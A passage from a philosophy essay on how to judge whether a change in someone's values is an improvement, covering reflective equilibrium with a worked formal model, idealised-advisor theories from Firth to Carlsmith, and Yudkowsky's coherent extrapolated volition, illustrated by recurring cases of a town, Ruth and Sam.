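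Sam could also describe what happened to him as a conversion. Knight can answer him by requiring people to take others' judgements seriously and to seek out experiences that offset the biases in their own past. A sect that discourages questions makes both difficult. The monk who spent years reading his order's critics is much better placed to do both. But the test now depends on a view about which experiences correct a bias and which create it. Ruth's former colleagues may say that grief distorted her judgement and that a few months back at the office would correct it.

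The town raises another difficulty because it involves many people, whereas Rawls and Daniels describe one person working out their own views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several ways of including others. Each person could seek their own equilibrium in the hope that all of them converge on the same principles, as Rawls, in his later work, hoped they would in politics. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Alice Baderin proposes that philosophers use the public's judgements about particular cases but not its theories, because those judgements are independent of the principles being examined. Any of these approaches could include the judgements of people in the town who were shamed as children, though none requires that the change be justified to every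 one of them.

### A formal model

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) defines "fit" and "agreement" exactly, in a model that a computer can run. A topic in the model is a list of sentences and their negations, with a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. These can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they can include a less obvious contradiction. A theory is a consistent set of sentences, called its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

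Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a position is:

- Account (A) measures how closely the theory's content matches the commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and of 0.3 for each sentence it entails that the person has not accepted.
- Systematicity (S) is higher when a theory derives a lot of content from few principles.
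- Faithfulness (F) measures how far the person has kept their initial commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each one they have dropped or denied, and none for adding new ones.

Let N be the number of sentences, leaving out negations. If a is the total penalty for account, f the total penalty for faithfulness, p the number of principles and c the number of sentences in the theory's content, then:

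A = 1 − (a/N)²

S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²

F = 1 − (f/N)²

Because of the squares, a single small misfit costs little and several together cost disproportionately more. The overall score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

Z = w₁A + w₂S + w₃F

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A position is in reflective equilibrium if its theory is consistent with its commitments and no other position has a higher score.

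A simplified version of the town's dispute needs five sentences:

1. Nobody deserves blame for anything another person did.
2. Nobody deserves blame for a relative's crimes.
3. A thief's son deserves no blame for the theft.
4. A forger's daughter deserves no blame for the forgery.
5. Children born outside marriage deserve blame for it.

Sentence 1 implies sentence 2 and rules out sentence 5, while sentence 2 implies sentences 3 and 4. The residents initially accept 2, 3, 4 and 5, and have never considered 1. In the old position, they keep all four and reject 1, and their theory has two principles, sentences 2 and 5. In the new position, they accept sentences 1 to 4 and reject 5, and their theory has one principle, sentence 1.

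Each theory entails exactly what the residents accept, so account is 1 for both positions. The old theory needs two principles to entail five sentences, so its systematicity is 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96, and its faithfulness is 1. The new theory has a systematicity of 1, but it contradicts one of the initial commitments, so its faithfulness is 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96. Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their examples. The last column of the table swaps the weights for systematicity and faithfulness.

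| Position | A | S | F | Z with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Z with weights 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| New | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.978 |

The new position wins with the first set of weights and loses with the second. Since the two positions are equal on account, the change counts as an improvement exactly when systematicity has more weight than faithfulness. (Residents who kept sentence 2 as their only principle and stopped judging the children either way would do just as well as those who declared them blameless. The model gives a single principle no extra credit for settling more cases.)

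The result also depends on whose commitments count as initial. If we start from those of today's residents, the new position gets a perfect score of 1 with either set of weights. The old position, which contradicts two of their commitments, gets 0.962 with the first set and 0.908 with the second. So when faithfulness has a heavy weight, each generation's position scores higher from its own starting point, and the dispute between old and new values remains unresolved. The new position scores higher from both starting points if faithfulness has a light weight.

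One reason to give faithfulness some weight is that initial commitments may have some credibility of their own. Another is that someone who abandons too many of them may have changed the subject. But Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to set the weights, which might be part of the method itself, vary with the topic, or be chosen by each person. Until someone justifies a choice, we cannot use the model to settle whether the town improved, though it does show what the two sides would be disagreeing about.

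The model also includes a procedure for reaching a good position. The person picks the theory with the highest score given their current commitments, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The score never falls at any step. In 500 simulations from random initial commitments, 95 per cent of the runs ended at the highest possible score. In three quarters of those, the final theory entailed all the commitments and nothing else. When Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights at random instead, the two figures were 88 and 65 per cent. In one of their examples, the initial commitments contradict each other and the procedure removes the contradiction.

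This shows that the method can be stated consistently, which some critics had doubted. The score measures only fit, economy and closeness to the starting point, so a higher score is not evidence that a person has better values.

### Bad starting points

Richard Brandt objected that making bad judgements coherent cannot improve them. He argued that people's confidence in a moral judgement is no reason to think it credible, and arranging such judgements into a system looked to him like "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". The example of the town partly supports his objection. The test favoured ending the shaming because the residents already thought a thief's son was blameless. A town that blamed whole families for everything could have started in equilibrium. In the model, ending the shaming there would have reduced faithfulness without improving account or systematicity.

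Beisbart and Brun reply that the wide method gives people more reason to revise bad judgements than Brandt allows. Some gamblers believe that a win is more likely after a run of losses, and they may accept a general principle that fits this belief. Their view is coherent on its own, but probability theory gives them reason to reject it, provided they are justified in accepting that theory. Similarly, a theory about blame and control could give the family-blaming town a reason for doubt, if its residents have other judgements that support such a theory. If they also blame toddlers and the sick, it is hard to see what would give them a reason to doubt their view.

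Beisbart and Brun also concede to Brandt that coherence can increase the credibility of beliefs but cannot create it from nothing, so some of the commitments in the final position must have credibility of their own. They leave the question of which ones do to theories of perception, memory, testimony and intuition. They also assume that people's sense of what is credible is reasonably reliable, and point out that anyone who is not a sceptic has to assume something similar. This is a fair general reply, but it helps less with a disputed change in values, where people on each side find different judgements credible.

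Psychological research gives another reason for caution. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of the wide method answer that people can use such findings as background theories to correct for the bias. That may be possible, but the study suggests that more reflection alone is not enough.

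Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath developed the problem of bad inputs further in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagined someone who holds, as a considered judgement, that killing people at random is morally required. The person might be informed and calm and have nothing to gain, so Rawls's conditions do not exclude this judgement. If the person applied the method faultlessly and still held the judgement, the method would seem to count it as justified. One response is to admit only judgements that the person is already justified in holding, but then something other than reflective equilibrium has to determine which judgements those are.

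Most defenders refuse to restrict the inputs in this way, because they think people should consider all the relevant theories when deciding what counts as justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the believer in random killing to a scientist who seems to follow scientific procedure but is so committed to creationism that their findings are unreasonable. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because other scientists can confront the creationist with fossils, and it is unclear what would play that role against the believer in random killing. T. M. Scanlon replies, more safely, that one can accept that someone has sought reflective equilibrium conscientiously without accepting that they are justified in believing the result.

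That reply defends the method by conceding that equilibrium is not enough. Suppose a man who thought random killing was wrong came to think it was required, and adjusted his other beliefs until everything fitted. His final view would pass a test of coherence alone. To call the change a corruption, we would have to appeal to how it came about or to what he now believes. In so clear a case, most people would rightly appeal to what he believes.

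Recent work on AI links coherence to accuracy, but it does not answer Brandt's objection because it did not test moral questions. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) studied language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text, and connected their work to reflective equilibrium. They call a set of answers coherent if a model finds them jointly probable, so that some of the answers help it predict the others. They had a small model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school mathematics problems in the light of its other answers, without telling it which were right. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent, and its accuracy on separate questions rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent. In another test, an even smaller model judged solutions to hard mathematics problems, some of them deliberately wrong but convincing.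 It rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it judged them one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how well related solutions fitted together. Qiu and colleagues explain the gains by what the model had already learned from its training text, which makes many coherent but false sets of answers improbable. Researchers can check mathematical results against known answers, but there are no agreed answers about values, and a model trained on what people have written may find a widespread prejudice very easy to predict. If most of the text had come from the town before it changed, answers that approved of the shaming might have been the most coherent. Qiu and colleagues also note that starting from a different model can direct the process towards different goals, including whatever values that model has learned.

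### Conservatism and rival equilibria

Brandt's remark about prejudice also expresses his worry that the method is too conservative. If people revise their judgements only when they have to, most of their values will survive, including bad ones. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weight given to faithfulness, as the example of the town shows. Beisbart and Brun add that people need to respect their initial commitments only enough to stay on the subject. A view on which promises have no force, for instance, hardly counts as a theory of promises. Beyond that, people can give up a judgement because it conflicts with a background theory, or because dropping it would let them explain more with simpler principles.

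These replies show that the method does not always protect existing values. But the less initial judgements count, the less we can use someone's earlier outlook to criticise a conversion like Sam's. Catherine Elgin's middle position seems about right. She gives initial commitments a presumption in their favour, so people need a reason to give them up. The shaming would then have had this presumption at first, and lost it when the residents could find no good reason to treat these children differently from the thief's son.

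Critics also object that there may be more than one equilibrium. People who start from different judgements can reach different equilibria, and so can one person who deals with the same conflicts in a different order. In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, the initial commitments support two rival principles equally well, and the simulated person ends up with one of them by chance. If Ruth's old and new priorities could each be part of an equilibrium, the method gives no reason to call her move from one to the other an improvement or a loss. That may be the correct result, since the two sets of priorities may be on a par in Chang's sense.

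It is more troubling if the family-blaming town has an equilibrium of its own. Scanlon advises tracing where two people's reasoning diverged and asking who made the better choice at that point. Perhaps one of them never considered an argument, or started from a judgement that they would now give up. If no such difference turns up, he thinks we should conclude that both views are equally justified, which is a form of pluralism but not necessarily relativism. Beisbart and Brun argue that no theory of justification can guarantee a single answer. Physicists have several rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, each better in some respects and worse in others, and nobody expects a new theory of justification to choose between them. Beisbart and Brun are right that this defect is not specific to reflective equilibrium. But a town's residents can't wait for a better theory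 as physicists can, because they have to decide how to treat the children who live there now.

### Whether the wide method is empty

Many of these replies widen the method by adding whatever would answer the critic, such as a theory of bias or a missing argument. Scanlon noticed that this threatens to make the method empty, since it could amount to the truism that people should consider the arguments for all possible views and assess them on their merits. Peter Singer called the method "close to vacuous". *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* makes the related complaint that Daniels's background theories must include everything relevant to morality, then everything relevant to those theories, and so on, until most of philosophy is involved.

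Scanlon thinks the charge is largely correct but not very damaging, because the wide method still excludes some ways of reasoning. Nobody may declare in advance that one class of judgements is justified on some other basis, or that another class doesn't count. A town elder who treats the traditional teaching on marriage as beyond question breaks this rule, and so does a reformer who dismisses every traditional judgement without considering it. Beisbart and Brun add that nobody should expect a general theory of justification to identify which moral intuitions to trust. Reliabilism, the view that beliefs are justified if they come from reliable processes, doesn't list the reliable processes either.

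That is a reasonable defence of the method as a theory of justification, but someone judging a change in values needs more. In the town, the case against the shaming rested on the judgement that people deserve blame only for what they could control, and on doubts about whether the shaming deterred anyone. The method showed where these considerations conflicted with the custom and ruled out a circular defence of it, but could not supply the considerations themselves. A resident who had never met one of the shamed children, or never heard the argument about control, might have reflected carefully for years and kept the custom.

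## Idealised advisors: what a better informed self would want

Careful reflection could not help the resident who had never met one of the shamed children, because it gave him no new facts or experiences. Several philosophers instead ask what someone would want, or approve of, if they knew everything relevant and reasoned without mistakes, and they use the answer as the standard. If this works, it avoids both value imposition and moral dogmatism, because the standard comes from a person's own responses, which may be very different from the ones they have now.

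### From the ideal observer to the advisor

Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern version in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his view, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. It has no personal interests or passions that bear on the case, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth leaves out moral facts to avoid circularly defining right acts as the ones that please someone who already knows which acts are right.

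Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, argues that we can predict what an ideal observer would think without being one, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. We can also learn from people of wide knowledge and good character, such as Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. But choosing Day as a guide assumes that her values were good, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

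Firth wrote that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, thinks this makes the observer too remote to guide anyone, and goes back to Adam Smith's impartial spectator. Smith thought that people construct this figure from ordinary life. They find others judging them, realise that some are misinformed or have a stake in the matter, and imagine a judge who is well informed and has no stake. A resident of the town could do this without knowing everything. However, if he imagined someone who applied the town's standards fairly, that spectator might approve of the shaming. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a universal spectator, who considers everyone an act affects. A spectator formed among slaveholders might take "all concerned" to mean only other slaveholders. The universal spectator rules out slavery,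 but only because we have already decided that the slaves' point of view counts.

Firth's observer is the same for everybody, which suits questions about how to treat other people. It is less useful to Ruth, because an observer with no interests of its own may have no view about whether she should care more about status or about company. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) starts instead from the person's own desires and tests them with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the available, relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, while nobody praises or blames them for what they want. Brandt counts any desire that survives this as rational for that person, whatever it is a desire for. A man who has despised universities since a teacher humiliated him might despise them less after repeatedly picturing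 what most of them are like.

In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton proposed an influential successor, an account of what is good for a person as distinct from what is morally good. He imagines a version of an actual person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls this version A+. On Railton's account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

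Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the liquids good for him and explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. People can therefore learn what is good for them without consulting an imaginary advisor. Lonnie might buy a bottle of 7-Up by chance, feel better, and after several such trips come to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Ruth's year with her father may have taught her something in the same way, even if she cannot say what. But Railton warns that such learning is unreliable, and that a person's culture can instil wants that go against their interests. Sam's sect could be a small culture of that kind.

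### Why the ideal self gives advice

A simpler account, on which something is good for A if A+ wants it for himself, commits what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. It overlooks that imagining someone in ideal conditions can change the facts that the answer should depend on. A+ doesn't want more information because he already has all of it, but A may need more.

*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) illustrates the point with a case that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player suffers a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she would lose control and hit her opponent. Copying her ideal self would therefore be a mistake, while an advisor who knew how angry she was would tell her to leave the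 court and calm down.

The difference between copying A+ and taking his advice matters for values too. Open-mindedness is worth having because one may be wrong. A+ is never wrong about the facts, so he may have little use for it. If A had to copy him, becoming more open-minded could count as a loss. As an advisor, A+ can still want A to be open-minded.

Extending Railton's account from what is good for someone to changes in what they value gives the following test:

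> A change is an improvement for A if A's idealised self would want A, as A is, to have the new value.

Asking for advice does not remove every distortion. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), an online essay, describes someone whose strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent than he was. If A+ shares this desire, he imagines being in A's condition as a catastrophic decline and wants to die, although A has not declined at all. Elizabeth Harman suggested fixing this by keeping the desire tied to A's actual level of intelligence, so that A+ wants only that A should not fall below it.

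The words "as A is" create another difficulty. If a woman has few options and no prospect of more, an advisor who takes her situation as given might want her to stop valuing what she cannot have, just to spare her frustration. The test would then approve an adaptive preference. Similarly, Sam's advisor might want him to value obedience if the sect punished members who didn't. We could tell the advisor to ignore such side effects and consider only whether the value is worth having for its own sake, but that is the question we hoped to answer by asking what the advisor would want.

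Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, raises a wider version of this problem. A+ cannot pass his own desires on to A unchanged, since a fine wine may be wasted on someone without the palate for it. He has to adjust them to A's situation, but Railton does not say by what standard. An instrumentally rational A+ might pursue his own aims at A's expense. We could require him to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for A, which is what the account was supposed to define. Shemmer proposes instead that A+ may give only advice he could justify, at least in principle, to someone A has good reason to trust. This restricts an A+ who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, since he may want A to convert too even though it could be unreasonable for A to do so.

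### Two advisors

A person whose values have changed could have two advisors. The early advisor is an idealised version of the person before the change, and the late advisor is an idealised version of the person after it. They know the same facts and reason equally well, but they start from different values, so they may want different things for the person. There are four possible combinations.

| Early advisor wants the person to have | Late advisor wants the person to have | Result |
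|---|---|---|
| The new value | The new value | An improvement from either starting point |
| The new value | The old value | A reason to change, followed by a reason to change back |
| The old value | The new value | Each advisor sides with the values they started from |
| The old value | The old value | A mistake from either starting point |

Giang, who wished he were less serious, could end up in the second row. His early advisor might want him to loosen up, while his late advisor might find that a looser life bores him.

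Which row Ruth belongs in depends on why she used to value status so highly. She already knew what she would have to give up for a partnership, but perhaps she had no idea how much other people's company could mean to her. Her early advisor does know, and so might want her to have her new priorities. Her late advisor will probably agree, unless the change was mainly an effect of grief and would not last. If both advisors want the new priorities, Ruth is in the top row. But if she valued status for its own sake, so firmly that knowing exactly what evenings with friends would be like would not have changed her mind, then her early advisor would want her to keep her old priorities, and she is in the third row.

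Sam's early advisor values independent judgement and knows exactly how the sect works, so he would almost certainly want Sam to stay out of it. The late advisor is harder to predict, because his view depends on why Sam obeys. If Sam obeys because he thinks the leader is wise and honest, and the leader is neither, the late advisor will want Sam to think for himself again. This puts Sam in the bottom row. But if the sect has taught Sam to value obedience for its own sake, the late advisor may still want him to obey, even knowing what the leader is like. This puts Sam in the third row.

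The test therefore distinguishes Ruth from Sam if she is in the top row and he is in the bottom one. This would be a good result, because it doesn't depend on an outsider's opinion of status or obedience. If both are in the third row, the test doesn't distinguish them, and each person's old and new selves still disagree even when better informed.

Railton's own definition does not resolve this, because it makes what is good for someone relative to a time. One thing can be good for the earlier Ruth and another for the later Ruth without contradiction. Even if that is true, it doesn't rank the two, and Railton sets aside the questions that arise when interests change. He does give one reason to hope the advisors will agree, observing that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. If the description of A+ settled everything A+ believes, which Railton calls a big "if", it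 might also largely settle what A+ wants. Two advisors who knew everything might then want much the same things.

Whether they would depends on how far information can change what a person values for its own sake. Tubert distinguishes desires that rest on other desires from those that do not. Someone who wants to catch the number 5 bus because it goes to the beach should lose that desire on learning that it goes elsewhere. The desire for a day at the beach may rest on no other desire, and Tubert's advisor treats it as part of the circumstances. Most of the values in dispute here are more like wanting a day at the beach. If advisors have to leave such values unchanged, each will repeat the values of the self they came from, and many changes will end up in the third row.

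Railton allows more than this. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* reports his suggestion that new information might change a person's ultimate desires simply as a matter of psychology, and objects that such changes could be quirks. Suppose that learning every fact about snails would, for no intelligible reason, make people want to count blades of grass. This would not show that counting grass was good for them. One reader replied that if people really were like that, counting grass would be in their interest, and that there is little reason to think they are. That reply is fair in the snail case, but the problem is harder to dismiss in Sam's. Vividly imagining years of devotion might make almost anyone devoted, and his two advisors might then agree for a bad reason.

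One could break the tie by favouring one advisor or by weighting each, as Pettigrew does with past and future selves, but the choice of weights would then decide the hard cases. It seems better to treat the third row as undecided and accept the verdict where the advisors agree for reasons that make sense from both starting points, though nobody knows how often they would agree.

### Whether one advisor could know every life

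The test assumes that someone could have full information in the first place. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that nobody could. Their central argument is roughly this:

1. To compare possible lives fairly, an advisor has to know what each would be like for the person living it.
2. Knowing what a life is like from the inside can require particular sensibilities, or a lack of certain experiences.
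3. Some lives require sensibilities or gaps in experience that exclude one another.
4. So no single advisor can know what all the lives are like and compare them.

Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, illustrates the third premise with a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Someone who tries licorice ice cream can still judge peach by the same taste, but someone who lives obtusely loses the sensitivity that the sympathetic life requires. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to change personality so completely that no settled character would remain to prefer either.

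If the advisor lived the lives one after another, the order would affect what each was like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls his example of first kisses, in which an advisor who has already had a few can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody. Erasing the advisor's memory between lives would make each one fresh, but the advisor would have nothing to compare at the end. If all the memories then came back at once, some particular personality would have to weigh them.

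Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He suggests that full information could mean everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. This makes the advisor more believable, but if the sect has left Sam unable to understand its critics, an advisor with the same limits could not understand them either.

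Another reply is to weaken the first premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea. He wants an idealised version of himself to know this without treating it as a reason to give him heroin. On this view, the advisor predicts how each life would feel and judges it by the person's present values, without taking on that life's passions. This seems sensible for heroin and for Sam's devotion. But an advisor who never feels the pull of a new value will tend to favour the old ones, so the earlier Ruth could use the same reasoning to dismiss the love of company that her year off would give her.

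Comparing two lives is easier than comparing all of them, and many people whose values have changed have lived both. John Stuart Mill thought that people who know two pleasures well are the ones to ask which is better. By that standard, Ruth is well placed to compare a life arranged around status with one arranged around other people. But Sam has also lived both with and without independence, and he prefers his life without it. Having lived both lives is not enough, because the second may have damaged a person's ability to judge the first.

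### How the facts are presented

David Velleman's objection, in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), applies even to an advisor with only one choice to consider. Brandt asks what a person would want after vividly representing the facts. But someone has to put those facts into words, pictures or some other medium, and different versions of the same fact can leave people with different desires, even if every version is accurate and vivid. So there may be no single answer to what a person would want if they knew the facts, unless we also say how they came to know them.

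For example, someone could tell Ruth that partners at her firm work 60 hours a week. They could also show her a film of a partner winning a difficult case, or one of the same partner missing a child's birthday. The figure and both films could be accurate. If the first film made her want the partnership and the second made her want to go home, it isn't clear which desire would count as informed.

Showing her everything would prevent the crudest kind of selection, but someone would still have to decide what to show first, how long to dwell on each thing, and whether to give her statistics or stories. Brandt could say that a desire is rational only if it survives every accurate presentation. A strong desire might pass, but if most desires depend on how someone describes their objects, the test would be little help in judging most changes. Alternatively, he could choose one form of presentation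 as the best, but he would need a reason other than that it produces the right desires.

The shaming probably looked quite different to residents who heard a sermon about the sanctity of marriage than to those who saw a child eating lunch alone. Many people will feel that the residents who saw the child learned more, and they may well be right, because the sermon left out what the custom did to the children. Velleman's argument at least gives a reason to be suspicious of a value that people keep only when the facts are described in one way.

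### An advisor too unlike the person

Rosati also has an argument that doesn't depend on whether an ideal advisor is possible. Its premise is that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about. But an advisor may need emotional capacities the person lacks. To understand how a tactless woman makes her friends feel, for instance, her advisor must be able to empathise with them. The woman may not care what such an advisor wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it.

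Asking the ideal self for advice deals with some of this. A labourer's ideal self who has learned to enjoy difficult mathematics need not want the labourer, who has no mathematical training, to spend evenings on theorems. But Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the difficulty remains. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country, and there is a music festival near his apartment. Idealised David loves music and would want David to go. Zhuang asks why this should give David a reason to go if he currently has no feeling for music. If it gives him a reason because he already loves music, then what is good for him depends on his present state of mind, whereas Railton wanted an independent standard.

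The argument seems too quick. David may have no feeling for music because he has never heard any, and yet be someone who would love it. Sobel makes a similar point about butter pecan ice cream. If someone would like it on trying it, it already suits him, even though he doesn't want it now. Parents appeal to this when they tell a child, "try it, you might like it". What an advisor wants is relevant to David if it reflects what he would enjoy with his own ears and temperament, but much less relevant if idealisation first had to turn him into somebody else.

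This could separate some cases where the two advisors disagree. Ruth seems to have had a capacity for friendship all along, but her work left little room for it. The sect may have needed two years of pressure to create Sam's devotion. The distinction is a matter of degree, though, and limiting people to their existing capacities can be a mistake. Someone who lacks empathy might be much better off acquiring it, even if it now seems alien to them.

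### Why idealise at all

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch raised a more basic question for people who think that attitudes create value, so that something is good for a person because of what they want. If desires create value, why not use the ones the person actually has? Sobel reports Enoch's comparison with a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check the battery and clean the mechanism, because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. If the time simply were whatever the watch showed, repairing it would be pointless. Enoch argues that improving a person's desires similarly makes sense if the desires track a value that exists independently of them.

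Philosophers who think attitudes create value therefore have two unattractive options. Using actual desires gives absurd results, because people often want things that would harm them. Idealised desires give more plausible results, but Enoch thinks these philosophers have no other reason to idealise, which makes the move ad hoc. He is more lenient towards those who offer idealisation as a revision of how people ordinarily think about value.

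Sobel answers that idealised desires can respond to what each option would really be like, rather than to its value. To find out which ice cream somebody likes best, a careful tester will have them cleanse their palate between flavours and will vary the order, so that they experience each flavour more accurately. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which flavour is best, or to believe that any flavour is best apart from the taster's liking it. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart does in one sense want to marry him, but her desire may really be for a marriage she has imagined rather than the one they would have.

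This answers Enoch for only some idealisations. It explains why an advisor should know what a life would be like, but not why the advisor should also be calm, impartial or free from inner conflict, since an angry person can have an accurate picture too. Sobel also accepts that an idealisation loses this support to the extent that it cannot provide a perfect forecast, and his own argument about first kisses suggests that nobody could have one for every life. But an accurate forecast of two or three lives may be possible, and might be enough to judge a change like Ruth's.

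### Choosing who to become

Joe Carlsmith has been drawn to the view that a person should value what an idealised version of them would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he doubts that there is a single such version. He imagines "galaxy Joe", who has full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world contains patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something Carlsmith lacks the concepts to understand. Carlsmith asks whether he should create that world or one full of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Carlsmith cannot, or he may have gone wrong. If nothing has value independently of what idealised selves want, it is hard to say what would make either answer correct.

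He also gives a more ordinary example. A novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but it regularly turns altruists into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do this to him. Does his idealised self read it? Before reading it he would call the effect brainwashing, and afterwards he would say that the book had opened his eyes. One possible sign of brainwashing is that the method would have worked with any message. This counts against the sect if its techniques could have made Sam devoted to any leader. But the sign also fits people's attachment to their home town, since they would have become attached to a different one if they had grown up there, and it may miss some harmful ideas that work only because of their content.

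Carlsmith considers where a correct method of idealisation could come from. Full information is the most promising candidate for a method that is correct regardless of what the person thinks of it. However, people who learn the same facts in a different order may end up with different values, and knowing all the facts does not settle a conflict between two things a person cares about. Requiring the idealised self to be empathetic or calm as well involves a value judgement. A person could instead use whichever method they now favour, but they may be torn between several, and this approach puts their present views about how to reflect beyond criticism. Using the method they would favour once idealised is circular, unless they can pick a method that the self it produces would endorse. That condition is too easy to meet, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could approve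 of the brainwashing for making him care about them.

Carlsmith concludes that if neither the facts nor a person's existing attitudes single out one idealised self, people must partly choose who to become. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self: "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." On this view, idealised selves are advisors whom a person can trust to different degrees.

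Carlsmith allows that different methods of idealising might converge, or at least rule some things out. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to torture cats, so devoting his life to that would be a mistake whichever of them he listened to. One reader of the essay suggests idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, and Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable in practice. Someone could then notice that they were becoming unrecognisable before they had gone very far, though a long series of acceptable steps could still lead to a result they would have hated at the start.

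His conclusion is more useful to someone deciding how to live than to someone judging a change that has already happened. If Ruth's idealised selves disagree, she can choose to stand by her new priorities, and perhaps there was never a further fact about which priorities were better for her. Sam could say that he has chosen too, but that depends on whether the sect left him able to choose otherwise, and his idealised selves cannot settle that by endorsing the result.

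### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity, as a way to guide a very powerful AI. Any list of values programmers wrote might leave out something important, so he wanted the AI to work out what people would want under better conditions. Suppose someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An AI that followed their choice would hand them the bleach. If it could separate what they want from what they believe, and correct the belief, it would bring them water.

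In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI works out what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The last condition covers people who dislike some of their own desires. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who has a sadistic wish to see a colleague fail and wishes she didn't. Yudkowsky also imagines people having "grown up farther together", so that the result reflects what they would learn from one another. He says the AI should rely on the extrapolation only where different ways of extrapolating give similar answers and different people's wishes support each other. It should also extrapolate and interpret these wishes as people would want it to.

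When idealised people still disagree, the AI weighs how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people have it. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The AI needs more agreement to steer people towards a narrower future, and it should hold back where their wishes conflict without a clear balance. This caution is sensible for something so powerful, since it makes it harder for one group to impose its values on everybody else.

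In the town, an AI following this proposal might find that nearly all the residents of thirty years ago would have opposed the shaming if they had known what it did to the children. If a large group would still have supported it, the two sides' wishes might have cancelled out. If the AI had then held back, the custom would have continued to harm children. The starting date could also matter, since extrapolating from today's residents might give a clear answer where extrapolating from their grandparents did not, just as Sam's two advisors can disagree.

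The other objections to idealisation also apply here, some more strongly. Letting people decide how to extrapolate their own wishes raises Carlsmith's circularity problem, which he compares to telling a divided group to use the best voting procedure to choose a voting procedure. Growing up together might also teach some people to defer to whoever argues most forcefully. The reader who recommended small steps also observes that the early stages of this process can change the balance of power between groups.

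Yudkowsky answers that he wanted a procedure that engineers could approximate, whereas most ideal-advisor theorists want to say what makes something good. An approximation does not need an advisor who has lived every possible life. To handle disagreements, he has pointed to a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which delegates for different views bargain and vote in an imaginary parliament. The delegates could also represent one person's conflicting idealised selves. But a parliament needs a rule for allocating seats, and the decision about Sam could depend on how many seats go to the selves he might have become if he had never joined the sect.

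## Arguments that a transition is a gain

If the people Sam might have become cannot agree about what he should value, consulting more of them will not help. Taylor suggests looking instead at the step from one outlook to the other. A transition argument is an attempt to show that this step was a gain, without claiming that the new outlook is finally correct. Showing that nobody manipulated Sam is not enough, because the argument is about what he got right or wrong in changing his mind.

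### Starting from what the other person accepts

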